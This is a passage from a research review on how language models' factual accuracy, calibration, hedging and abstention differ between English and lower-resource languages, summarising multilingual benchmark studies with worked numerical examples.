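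Srey and colleagues then trained two Qwen3.5 models to give each German or Hindi statement the same evidence score as its English version. The training needed no true-or-false labels. In the 4B model, AUROC on Hindi statements held back from training rose from 57.0% to 70.5%, compared with 87.9% in English. German rose from 85.0% to 87.4%. In the 2B model, Hindi rose less, from 51.4% to 57.1%. When the researchers instead trained the models to match both probabilities to their English values, Hindi hardly changed and German got worse in both models.

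They also had the 4B model write Hindi biographies of 50 people, and an AI judge checked the claims.

| Hindi biographies | Correct claims per person | False claims per person | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.2 | 8.5 | 27.5% |
| Matching the evidence score | 3.6 | 7.3 | 32.9% |
| Matching both probabilities | 2.7 | 5.6 | 32.4% |

False claims here are total claims minus correct ones. Matching the evidence score removed about one false claim in seven and added some correct ones. Matching both probabilities removed a third of the false claims, mostly because the model wrote less. The shorter biographies might be better for a user who wants to avoid being misled. With either method, it is unclear whether the model had stopped stating guesses as facts or had recalled more.

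These results weaken the idea that a higher error rate in Hindi must come from facts the model never learnt. Srey and colleagues also had to train for factual transfer deliberately, because general multilingual ability had left a large gap. Preference data might help close it, but this study gives no direct evidence of that.

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, used DPO to try to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. He studied questions with several acceptable answers. For example, a model asked for the nationality of someone with two citizenships may favour one answer in English and another in Bulgarian. In each DPO pair, the preferred answer was the one the model favoured in the other language, and the rejected answer was the one it favoured in English.

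DPO moved the English answers in the intended direction in all nine combinations of language and pairing method, but the change was statistically significant in only two, one for German and one for Bulgarian. DPO barely changed answers about ordinary facts outside the training set. On multiple-choice questions about everyday culture, the model chose the option typical of the target country 32.7% of the time both before and after training. Telling the model to answer as a person from that country raised the figure to 86.0%. Manev also tried steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, but it changed many answers that had needed no correction.

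Manev measured whether answers agreed between languages without judging which answer was right, so his results do not show that DPO improves factuality. They do suggest that a few factual pairs can teach a model narrow preferences. A model trained on English pairs about officials' birth years may give better answers about similar officials without learning to admit ignorance more generally. Manev also cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who try to transfer truthfulness itself from languages with plenty of data.

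### Whether good transfer defeats the hypothesis

The language of preference data may matter little if most of an improvement carries over from English and English comparisons work about as well as translated ones. This objection is strong for general answer quality in European languages. The TruthfulQA results also support it for at least one kind of truthfulness, and in *CroCo* even a reward model trained without non-English preference data gave useful scores.

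Even fairly good transfer can leave a substantial gap in fabrication between English and other languages. In the district official example, a reward lead of 3β for admitting ignorance reduced fabrication in English to 31% of answers. If 80% of that lead carried over to Swahili, the lead there would be 2.4β. The ratio of fabrications to admissions would fall from 9:1 to about 0.82:1 (9 × e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.82), and the model would still fabricate 45% of its answers. If only 11% carried over, as in the DPO experiment on Aya, it would fabricate about 87%. Win rates and reward differences use different scales, so these figures are illustrations, not predictions of how real models would behave.

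A model's win rate can also fall when its answers become more honest. Suppose a judge prefers a trained model's Swahili answers to the old model's on 60 of 100 prompts, and five of the prompts call for facts that the trained model cannot supply. At first it makes up an answer to all five, and the judge, who cannot check them, prefers three of these to the old model's answers. If the trained model later replies "I don't know" to all five, and the judge rejects each reply as unhelpful, its win rate falls from 60% to 57%.

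The choice of test questions makes this problem worse. Dang and colleagues measured win rates on instructions from a set whose creators had avoided references to particular cultures or places. That makes the instructions easier to translate fairly, but it excludes questions such as when a Tanzanian official was born. A model could improve on every prompt in the set and still invent local facts as often as before.

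Preference training that transfers well across languages may also spread a harmful habit. In the study by Yang and colleagues, English DPO nearly doubled the average length of answers across the five languages, and two further rounds made them a third longer again despite a penalty for length. If English judges reward long answers without checking them, training that transfers well will make the model's Swahili answers longer too.

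None of these experiments trained a model to say "I don't know" in English and then measured how often it did so in another language. The OLMo 3 checkpoints that Moon tested could be used for a first check, because preference training raised the model's abstentions on English trivia questions from 48% to 70%. If abstention carried over as well as answer quality did in Llama 3, about 17 points of that 22-point rise would appear in a language such as Spanish. If it carried over only as well as DPO's effects did in Aya, the rise in that language would be about two points.

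## Confidence and abstention across languages

A model can abstain at the right times only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. If that signal is weaker in Swahili than in English, training the model to answer honestly in Swahili will be difficult even with good preference data. Researchers study the signal by measuring the model's confidence. Whether an answer's wording matches that confidence is a separate question, which matters more to users because they see only the words.

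### How to read and score confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is usually the probability it gives to the option it picks. A free answer has no fixed options, so researchers may average the probabilities of its words. They may also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct and use the probability of "True", or ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 80%. They may also ask the same question several times and count how often each answer appears. If seven out of ten answers give 1952 as an official's birth year, confidence in 1952 is 70%.

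To calculate ECE, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and apply this formula:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a model answers ten questions about officials in Swahili, and its answers fall into two groups.

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 3 (50%) | 40 points too confident |
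| 4 | 25% | 2 (50%) | 25 points too unconfident |

ECE is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 34 points. Average confidence is 64% and accuracy is 50%, a gap of only 14 points, because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel in the averages but not in ECE. ECE measures the size of the mismatch but not its direction. A model that got half its answers right and gave every answer 16% confidence would also have an ECE of 34 points, even though it would be underconfident.

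ECE can also be zero for a model whose confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets half its answers right and gives every one 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

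The language of the prompt can also shift these scores. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had ten open models judge their own answers in six languages. When they kept the answers fixed and changed only the language of the request to judge them, expected calibration error moved by up to 0.04. One correct French answer got a confidence of 1.00 when the request was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. Marking also matters, because a lenient judge makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. An AI judge accepted so many wrong multiple-choice answers that it would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8.

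### What English examples do to confidence elsewhere

SFT alone can raise a model's confidence in languages that its training examples barely cover. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *The Alignment Paradox*) fine-tuned three pretrained models on collections of mainly English example answers. They tested the models on two sets of translated multiple-choice questions, MMLU-ProX in 29 languages and GlobalMMLU in 42. The table gives averages across all GlobalMMLU languages for two of the collections, OpenHermes and Tulu 3.

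| Model and SFT data | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | ECE after SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 → 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% → 35.9% | 0.051 → 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 → 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% → 39.1% | 0.041 → 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.032 |
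| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% → 44.0% | 0.023 → 0.073 | 0.038 |

Calibration got worse in every row, with declines ranging from severe in the small Gemma model to slight in Mistral. In Yoruba, which Huang and colleagues say was absent from the training examples, accuracy stayed the same while confidence rose. The results on MMLU-ProX were less uniform. Gemma's accuracy there nearly doubled after training on OpenHermes, from 13.7% to 25.3%, and Mistral's ECE fell slightly with both datasets.

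Label smoothing prevented most of the damage. In ordinary SFT, the target is a probability of 100% for the next word of the example answer, so training keeps pushing the model towards certainty. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 takes 10% of the target and spreads it evenly over all the possible words. With only four possible words, the target would be 92.5% for the right one and 2.5% for each of the others. Accuracy on GlobalMMLU stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary SFT. The researchers smoothed only the SFT data and needed no examples in low-resource languages, so the improvement, like the overconfidence, carried over from English.

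None of these results involved preference training, so they show that overconfidence in Yoruba can arise a stage earlier. This supports the rival explanation that models already differ between languages before preference training begins. The averages don't show that the overconfidence is worse outside English, since English models also become overconfident in post-training.

### Too little confidence outside English

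The largest comparison of English with other languages, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested eight families of finished models on MMMLU, a professionally translated version of MMLU in 15 languages, and on a reading test in 122 language variants. The MMMLU results below show English beside the average of the other 14 languages.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
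|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 34.2% | 74% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71% | 57% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 20.7% | 26.8% | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82% | 73% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 28.7% | 27.2% | 65% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in English, though the difference is very small in Qwen3. Olmo 3 is the exception because its English calibration is poor too. All eight models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better in English. Zhou and colleagues point out that Qwen3's pretraining text covered 119 languages and Qwen2.5's only 29, which fits the smaller gap in Qwen3. Pretraining, rather than preference data, could therefore explain much of the difference between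 languages.

Llama had a higher ECE outside English, where it was underconfident. In English it was right 61.2% of the time with an average confidence of 58.8%. In the other languages it was right 41.2% of the time with an average confidence of 34.5%. Aya, whose developers prioritized multilingual coverage, was overconfident in every language, including English. Its confidence averaged 77% on MMMLU, where it got about half the questions right. Adding more languages to post-training may therefore make a model about equally overconfident across languages instead of better calibrated.

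The size of Llama's underconfidence is doubtful. Its average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese. If the probabilities of the four options added up to 100%, the most likely option would have at least 25%, so some probability must have gone to text other than the option letters. That lowers measured confidence without showing that the model doubted its answer. The reported ECE for Chinese, 41.9%, is also too high to be consistent with the published averages. ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome (100% for a right answer, 0% for a wrong one), which is about 36 points for Chinese. The evidence that English has an advantage looks stronger. AUROC doesn't depend on grouping the answers, and English stayed ahead when the researchers scored the full text of each option or let the model write out its choice.

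Outside English, Llama is only slightly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which is the most serious weakness for abstention. In English, its confidence averaged 68.0% when it was right and 44.2% when it was wrong. In other languages the averages were 37.8% and 31.5%, and in Swahili they were 34.2% and 30.3%. Llama's AUROC in Swahili was 61%, so a model that used this confidence to decide when to say "I don't know" would do only somewhat better than chance.

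The model's earlier layers can provide better confidence estimates than its last one. Text passes through 32 layers in this Llama model, and normally only the last produces probabilities. Zhou and colleagues also converted the output of earlier layers into probabilities, and recorded the probability each layer assigned to the model's final answer. English calibration improved through to the last layer. Most other languages were best calibrated in a late-intermediate layer, from about the 24th on, and got worse after that. Averaging the better layers for each language reduced Llama's ECE from 22.4% to 6.0% without retraining, although choosing the layers requires several hundred labelled questions per language.

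The researchers infer that English-centred alignment (SFT and preference training) biases the last layers towards English at the expense of other languages. They did not test this by comparing a model before and after alignment, and pretraining on mostly English text could have the same effect. A comparison with Huang's results provides weak evidence that post-training contributes. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had an average ECE of 0.023 over 42 languages, while Meta's post-trained version had 0.222 over 15 languages in tests by Zhou and colleagues, at almost the same accuracy. But the two teams calculated confidence differently and used different translations, which may account for some or all of the difference.

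### One threshold in 51 languages

Commercial systems also show lower confidence outside English, and researchers have compared languages on questions that the model answers correctly in both English and the other language. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, studied "decision interfaces" from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. A developer writes a question with fixed options, and the interface returns a probability for each. The developer might let software act when the top option's probability reaches 0.9 and send all other cases to a person.

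The researchers sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages through each interface and asked what the user wanted. For a request to tell the time, OpenAI's model chose the correct option with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, and only the English request passed the threshold.

When a model classified a request correctly in both English and another language, its confidence was more likely to clear the 0.9 threshold in English. Averaged over the 50 other languages, the gap was 11.2 percentage points for OpenAI's model, 11.7 for Microsoft's and 8.6 for Perplexity's, and it favoured English in every comparison. Expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal this gap in OpenAI's model. ECE differed from its English value by at most 1.8 points in any language, while the share of requests clearing the threshold differed by up to 32 points.

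Part of the gap is justified, because the models are less accurate in most other languages. Yao and colleagues therefore gave each language its own threshold, set so that about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The share of requests accepted was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. So the models, like Llama, were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English.

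Translated test data do not seem to explain the result, since it also appeared on 622 requests that speakers of 16 African languages wrote themselves. Human translations of these requests into English cleared the threshold 25 to 33 points more often than the originals. When the researchers machine-translated the main set of requests into English first, the gap on items correct in both languages shrank to 0.8 to 1.4 points.

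This finding goes against the simplest reading of the hypothesis. Compared on equal terms, the models were less sure of themselves in Swahili than in English, and at most 8.2% of the accepted answers were wrong in any language. But picking a user's intention from a list requires no knowledge of obscure facts, and the interface doesn't let the model invent any. Confidence that is too low on this kind of task can be far too high on another. On a second task, judging how one sentence relates to another, 29% of the accepted Urdu answers from OpenAI's model were wrong.

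### How an unsure model writes a confident sentence

The confidence a researcher measures in a model's open answer depends on which words they look at. Suppose the model begins a reply about a district official with "He was born in", then gives 1952 a probability of 12% and every other year less. If it writes 1952, the sentence reads the same as it would if that year had a probability of 99%. To show doubt, the model would need to write "perhaps" or "I'm not sure" before it reached the year. How likely it is to do that depends largely on the style it has learnt from example answers and preference comparisons. In a language where it rarely saw such openings, the model could write firm sentences about facts it barely knows.

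Averaging the word probabilities further hides the model's uncertainty. If the only word that matters has a probability of 12% and the nine others have 99% each, the geometric mean is (0.99⁹ × 0.12)^(1/10), or about 80%. The answer looks confident, although the word that matters was little better than a guess.

Something like this may have happened when Zhou and colleagues had Llama write out solutions to mathematics problems and averaged its word probabilities in this way.

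| Language | Correct | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 15.4% | 79% |
| German | 55% | 29.1% | 84% |
| French | 41% | 43.2% | 84% |
| Bengali | 18% | 69.1% | 87% |

The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout. Even if it wasn't, most of the Bengali calibration error must come from overconfidence, because underconfidence can contribute no more than the model's accuracy, which was 18%. Confidence barely changed between languages, while accuracy fell by 46 points. So the same model that seemed underconfident outside English on multiple-choice questions was highly overconfident in its written solutions. Its stated confidence was also less reliable outside English, with an ECE of 23.8% compared with 12.8% in English.

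A model's stated confidence may have little to do with its internal probabilities. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compared the two word by word in machine translation and found no significant correlation, although stated confidence located errors about as well as the internal measures did. The two may come from different processes, so a model that states high confidence is not necessarily misreporting a lower internal estimate.

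### Hedging words

Preference training could affect wording directly, since raters see a model's words but not its probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfident wording to RLHF and reports that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty, but it studied only English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended the work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. It tested three models on about 7,500 multiple-choice questions per language. Each prompt included ten sample answers, five that expressed certainty and five that expressed uncertainty, using phrases that crowdworkers had supplied. Crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency in the language then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded.

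GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. These rates depend on both how GPT-4o worded its answers and how often it was right, and it was right less often outside English. The honesty gap concerns only the wrong answers, and the published figures allow an estimate of how many of those GPT-4o worded strongly.

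| GPT-4o | English | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with strong wording | 42% | 53% | At most 41% | 80% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| All answers that were wrong | 19% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Wrong answers with strong wording | 25% | 37% | At most 27% | 59% |

The last row is approximate because it is the product of the first two rows divided by the third. It shows a large difference between English and Mandarin that unequal knowledge alone can't explain. The pattern follows the habits of speakers, who according to earlier linguistic research hedge more in Japanese and use stronger expressions in German and Mandarin. GPT-4o may have learnt those habits from ordinary text. The pattern doesn't follow the supply of preference data, since Mandarin has more than most languages, and Japanese, with less, has similar results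 to English. All five languages have plenty of text, so the study doesn't show what happens in Swahili or Bengali.

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong almost as often when it used strong wording as it was overall. In French, 62.7% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 62.8% of all its answers. In English, the figures were 38.0% and 40.6%. For this model, the difference between languages in confident errors comes almost entirely from accuracy.

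Readers also interpret hedges differently across languages. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, and on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. If a developer trained a model to hedge equally often in both languages, more readers would rely on the hedged answers in Japanese without checking them.

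The prompts in this study asked models to express certainty or doubt, which they seldom do unprompted. People rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. There is little evidence on unprompted hedging in languages with less text. Yeom and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krause and colleagues in which answers to Hindi and Amharic trivia questions contained no more hedging as accuracy dropped. The hypothesis predicts this, but weak knowledge combined with a fixed style of answering would also produce it.

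### Abstention

Early work on abstention examined whether methods developed in English would work in other languages. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, tested such methods on GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, with seven South Asian languages as the low-resource group. They counted a decision as correct if the model abstained when its answer would have been wrong, or answered when it would have been right. The methods performed up to 20.5% worse in the low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

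Aya stated varied confidence values in well-resourced languages, but in the others it repeated a single value, such as 0.8, for almost every question. The share of correct decisions fell from 61.3% to 48.6%. A developer can't use a constant value to decide when the model should abstain, whatever the threshold.

Feng and colleagues tried asking for feedback in other languages. The model proposes an answer, writes three comments on whether the answer is correct, and uses them to judge it true or false. It abstains if it judges the answer false. On Aya's MMLU questions in the low-resource languages, 55.1% of decisions were correct when the comments were in the language of the question, 59.9% when they were in English and 63.5% when they were in three related languages. The method improved on the best alternative by up to 9.2%. The models tested are several generations old, so the figures are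 mainly of historical interest.

The measure can also distort comparisons between languages, because always abstaining scores higher in languages where the model knows less. If a model knows 30% of the answers, always abstaining is correct 70% of the time, but if it knows 80%, only 20% of the time. On MMLU, decisions based on GPT-4's stated confidence were correct more often in the low-resource languages (48.7%) than in the others (43.2%), perhaps because abstaining was right more often there.

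Abstaining well also requires a definition of the model's knowledge. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes knowledge stored in a model's parameters, which at least one wording of a question can elicit, from knowledge the model produces reliably under every wording tested. If a translation counts as another wording, a model that gives the official's birth year in English but not in Swahili has the fact stored but doesn't produce it reliably. Answering "I don't know" in Swahili would then be honest about what the model can recall in that language, though it could have found the year by working through English.

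Models appear to represent whether they can answer a question in similar ways across languages. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, examined models' internal activations as they processed questions they could and couldn't answer. In every language, the middle to middle-upper layers encoded the difference between the two kinds of question, and the differences between languages followed a linear pattern. The researchers used that pattern to transfer the ability to recognise unanswerable questions from one language to another without training. This result and the better calibration that Zhou and colleagues found before the last layer suggest that, in a low-resource language, a model may often have a usable internal signal that it doesn't know the answer, but not use it when responding. Preference data could teach it to do so, though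 neither study tried that.

Newer results show that abstention rates can rise in one language at a time. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. Under an ordinary prompt, most models rarely abstained, and only two versions of Qwen3 did so often, about 25% of the time. A prompt that warned of unsolvable problems raised abstention in every model. With this prompt, the models built to be multilingual identified unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they also rejected more solvable problems in French than in English, and the most in Greek.

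French-Alpaca-8B and Llama-Krikri-8B each abstained most in the language they were adapted to, French and Greek respectively, on both unsolvable and solvable problems. Adaptation seems to have made the models more likely to abstain in that language without making them much better at distinguishing the two kinds of problem. A higher abstention rate in Swahili after new preference training would therefore be weak evidence of honesty unless researchers also measured how often the model abstained on questions it could have answered.

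Outright refusals are a different behaviour and much rarer. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open medical questions to four commercial models in each of nine languages and counted replies that declined to answer and gave no information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions overall, with no refusals in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. These models therefore almost always gave Swahili and Zulu speakers some kind of medical answer, correct or not. The paper attributes the refusals to safety or scope restrictions, so the counts don't measure how often a model abstains because it lacks the answer.

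## Factual error rates across languages and their other causes

Models rarely refuse a question in any language, so the risk to a Swahili speaker depends mostly on how often the answers are wrong. Researchers have measured error rates in dozens of languages but disagree about whether the rates are higher in languages with less text.

The studies disagree partly because they test different things. A recall test, for example, requires the model to give a district official's birth year without any source text. A fidelity test supplies an article that contains the year and checks whether the answer is consistent with the article. Recall matters more for the hypothesis, because a model given the article has no missing fact to invent.

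### Biographies in 19 languages

In 2024 two teams extended FActScore, a method developed for English, to other languages. In FActScore, a language model splits a long answer into single-fact statements and checks each one against a reference, usually Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of statements that the reference supports.

In *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) asked six open models for biographies of 485 well-known people in 19 languages. They translated the biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. The table groups the languages by their share of Common Crawl. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the average number of statements and the average score.

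| Languages | Statements per biography | Score | Supported statements | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 71.8% | 59 | 23 |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 73 | 69.3% | 51 | 22 |
| Medium-resource, such as Korean and Hindi | 59 | 61.3% | 36 | 23 |
| Low-resource, such as Bengali and Swahili | 34 | 47.6% | 16 | 18 |

The score falls by a third between English and the low-resource group, but the number of unsupported statements hardly changes. The models wrote shorter biographies with far fewer supported statements. If they had invented a statement for every fact they lacked, the number of unsupported statements should have been higher in the low-resource group. They did not become more careful either, since the biographies went from about two unsupported statements for every five supported ones in English to slightly more unsupported than supported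 statements in the low-resource group.

The group averages hide large differences between languages and between people. FActScore penalises biographies with fewer than ten statements, which probably lowers the scores for low-resource languages a little. The averages include few biographies in Malay and Javanese because the models rarely wrote in those languages when asked to.

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-FAct*, found a different order of languages. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies in nine languages of people who led their countries in 2015. Swahili scored well, along with English, Spanish, French and German, while Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Bengali scored lower. The amount of text cannot explain this order, since Chinese has about 500 times Swahili's share of Common Crawl. Only the five languages that scored well use the Latin alphabet. A shared spelling of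 names may help a model connect a Swahili question about a president with what it learnt from English text, but the study did not test this.

Even where the scores were similar, English biographies contained many more correct facts. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 in low-resource languages. Both models are now several generations old.

### Thirty languages without a clear pattern

The largest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), found no link between error rates and the amount of text in a language. It tested recall in 30 languages with 11 open models from six families. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions from articles in each language's Wikipedia, and the models answered them at length without access to the articles. A detector with access to the articles then marked the tokens in each answer that it classified as hallucinated.

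Every detector misses some errors and flags some correct text, so the researchers adjusted for both:

estimated rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (catch rate × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and the catch rate is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 100 of 1,000 tokens, with a precision of 80% and a catch rate of 64%, the estimated hallucination rate is (0.8 × 100) / (0.64 × 1,000), or 12.5%.

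The models hallucinated between 7% and 12% of their tokens on average across the languages. Rates for individual languages ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the size of its Wikipedia.

Model families that officially supported more languages had higher error rates. The correlation was 0.88, but the reported p-value of 0.049 implies only about five data points. Gemma 2, which had the lowest rates, officially supports only English, whereas EuroLLM supports 35 languages. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, which predicts that a model developed for English users would do badly in other languages. However, the families also differ in pretraining data, size and style of answer, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of preference data.

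### Answers based on a supplied article

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested whether models stick to a source text in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The models read a Wikipedia article and answered questions whose answers appeared in it word for word. A small classifier, trained separately for each language, marked any tokens in the models' answers that the article did not support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one marked token.

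| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B (based on Qwen) | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B (based on Llama) | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models had their lowest error rate in English and their highest in Icelandic. Gaps in the models' knowledge cannot explain this pattern, because the article contained every answer. The models may have read or written Icelandic badly, or the classifier may have marked correct Icelandic as unsupported. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms are more likely in languages with less text.

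The classifiers were trained on false answers written by GPT-5-mini. In tests on similar answers, the Danish and German classifiers labelled almost the same share of tokens correctly, about 90%. The models' higher error rates in Danish than in German are therefore harder to attribute to the classifiers than their higher rates in Icelandic are. Even so, a classifier that mislabels 10% of tokens in a test gives only a rough measure of rates of 1% to 8%, the range of the four larger models' token-level error rates in English, German and Danish.

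### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | Test | Questions | Unit of error | Model sizes | More errors with less text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chataigner and colleagues | Recall | Same people in every language | Statement | 7–72 billion parameters | Yes |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Recall | Same leaders in every language | Statement | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Only partly |
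| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Recall | Different in each language | Token | 2–9 billion | No |
| Thoresen and Smart | Fidelity | Based on articles supplied in each language | Token and whole answer | 0.6–70 billion | Yes |

The choice of questions may matter most. Chataigner and colleagues needed people with a page in each of 19 language editions of Wikipedia, so their list leans heavily towards Americans and English speakers. A model's training data will contain far more about these people in English than in Tamil. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used each language's own articles, which gives Sindhi a fairer choice of subjects but makes difficulty hard to compare across languages. They kept only articles of at least 2,000 characters that showed signs of collaborative editing. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass this filter may cover unusually well-known subjects.

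Counting hallucinated tokens rather than false facts can also hide a gap between languages. A 100-word Swahili answer might contain three facts, and a 100-word English answer ten. If each has one false fact that takes up ten words, 10% of the words in both answers are hallucinated, but a third of the Swahili facts are false, compared with a tenth of the English ones. A model that writes vaguely in Sindhi could therefore have a low rate of hallucinated tokens while giving the reader very little information. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues say they measured whether answers were correct, not how much they covered.

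Measuring errors by token can also distort comparisons in the other direction. Models split words into more tokens in languages with less text, which gives the classifier more chances to mark one as hallucinated. Thoresen and Smart suggest this as a possible reason for the higher token rates they found in Icelandic. It should have less effect on the share of answers with any error, but a false alarm on a single token is enough to count an answer as hallucinated.

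The adjustment for detector errors may also make languages look more alike than they are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 30% of the tokens in its test passages are hallucinated, 87% of its flags are right. Real answers probably contain fewer errors than the test passages, where GPT-4 inserted them deliberately, so a smaller share of flags will be right, but the formula still uses 87%. If two languages had true rates of 5% and 10%, the formula would estimate 9.5% and 13.6%, making the second language's rate look about 43% higher when it is actually double.

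These numbers are invented, and it is unclear how strong the effect was in the real study. The researchers checked part of their method by hiring people to label errors in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The detector scored much lower against these labels than against GPT-4's. In German, a score combining precision and recall fell from 89.5% to 65.0%. The final error-rate estimates changed less, because they depend on the ratio between precision and recall. For Llama's Arabic answers, for example, the estimate was 9.2% with GPT-4's labels and 10.2% with human ones. Across the five languages, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. However, all of the labelled text contained errors that GPT-4 had inserted, so the check does not show how well the detector finds a model's own mistakes.

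On balance, the evidence suggests that models recall facts better in some languages than in others when asked the same questions. The finding of no correlation is a good reason not to assume that every language with little text has a high error rate, but it does not show that a model is equally reliable in English and Sindhi.

### Anthropic's multilingual test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model since replaced by newer ones, reports a test of "multilingual factual honesty". The test uses ECLeKTic, a Google dataset with questions in English, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Portuguese and Spanish. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that exists in only one language, and the dataset includes translations of the question.

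This design can test whether a model carries facts from one language to another. If the only article about an official is in Korean, a model that gives his birth year in Korean but not in Hindi has probably learnt the fact but failed to recall it in Hindi. Anthropic left out the translations and used only the questions in their original languages, so its version tests whether a model knows Korean facts when asked in Korean, but not whether it can recall them in other languages.

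In its factual tests, Anthropic grades answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Its main measure is a net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. This matches Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with the threshold at 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. Suppose one model gets 40% of questions right and 50% wrong and gives uncertain answers to 10%, while another gets 30% right and 20% wrong and gives uncertain answers to 50%. The first answers more questions correctly, but its net score is −10 points, while the second's is +10.

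Opus 4.6 had the highest net score of the Claude models in the test when it used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons before answering. With higher reasoning effort, it gave the most correct answers but had a slightly lower net score, so its wrong answers must have increased by more than its correct ones. The extra reasoning seems to have led it to attempt questions where it would have done better to admit uncertainty.

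Anthropic presents these results in charts, and the accompanying text gives no rates and does not compare English with the other 11 languages. Separate rates for each language would be hard to compare, because each language has its own questions, but they would let a reader calculate how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one. In the invented example, this rate is 83% for the first model (50 out of 60) and 29% for the second (20 out of 70). A net score combines this rate with the model's knowledge, so a low score in Hindi could reflect either a high rate or limited knowledge.

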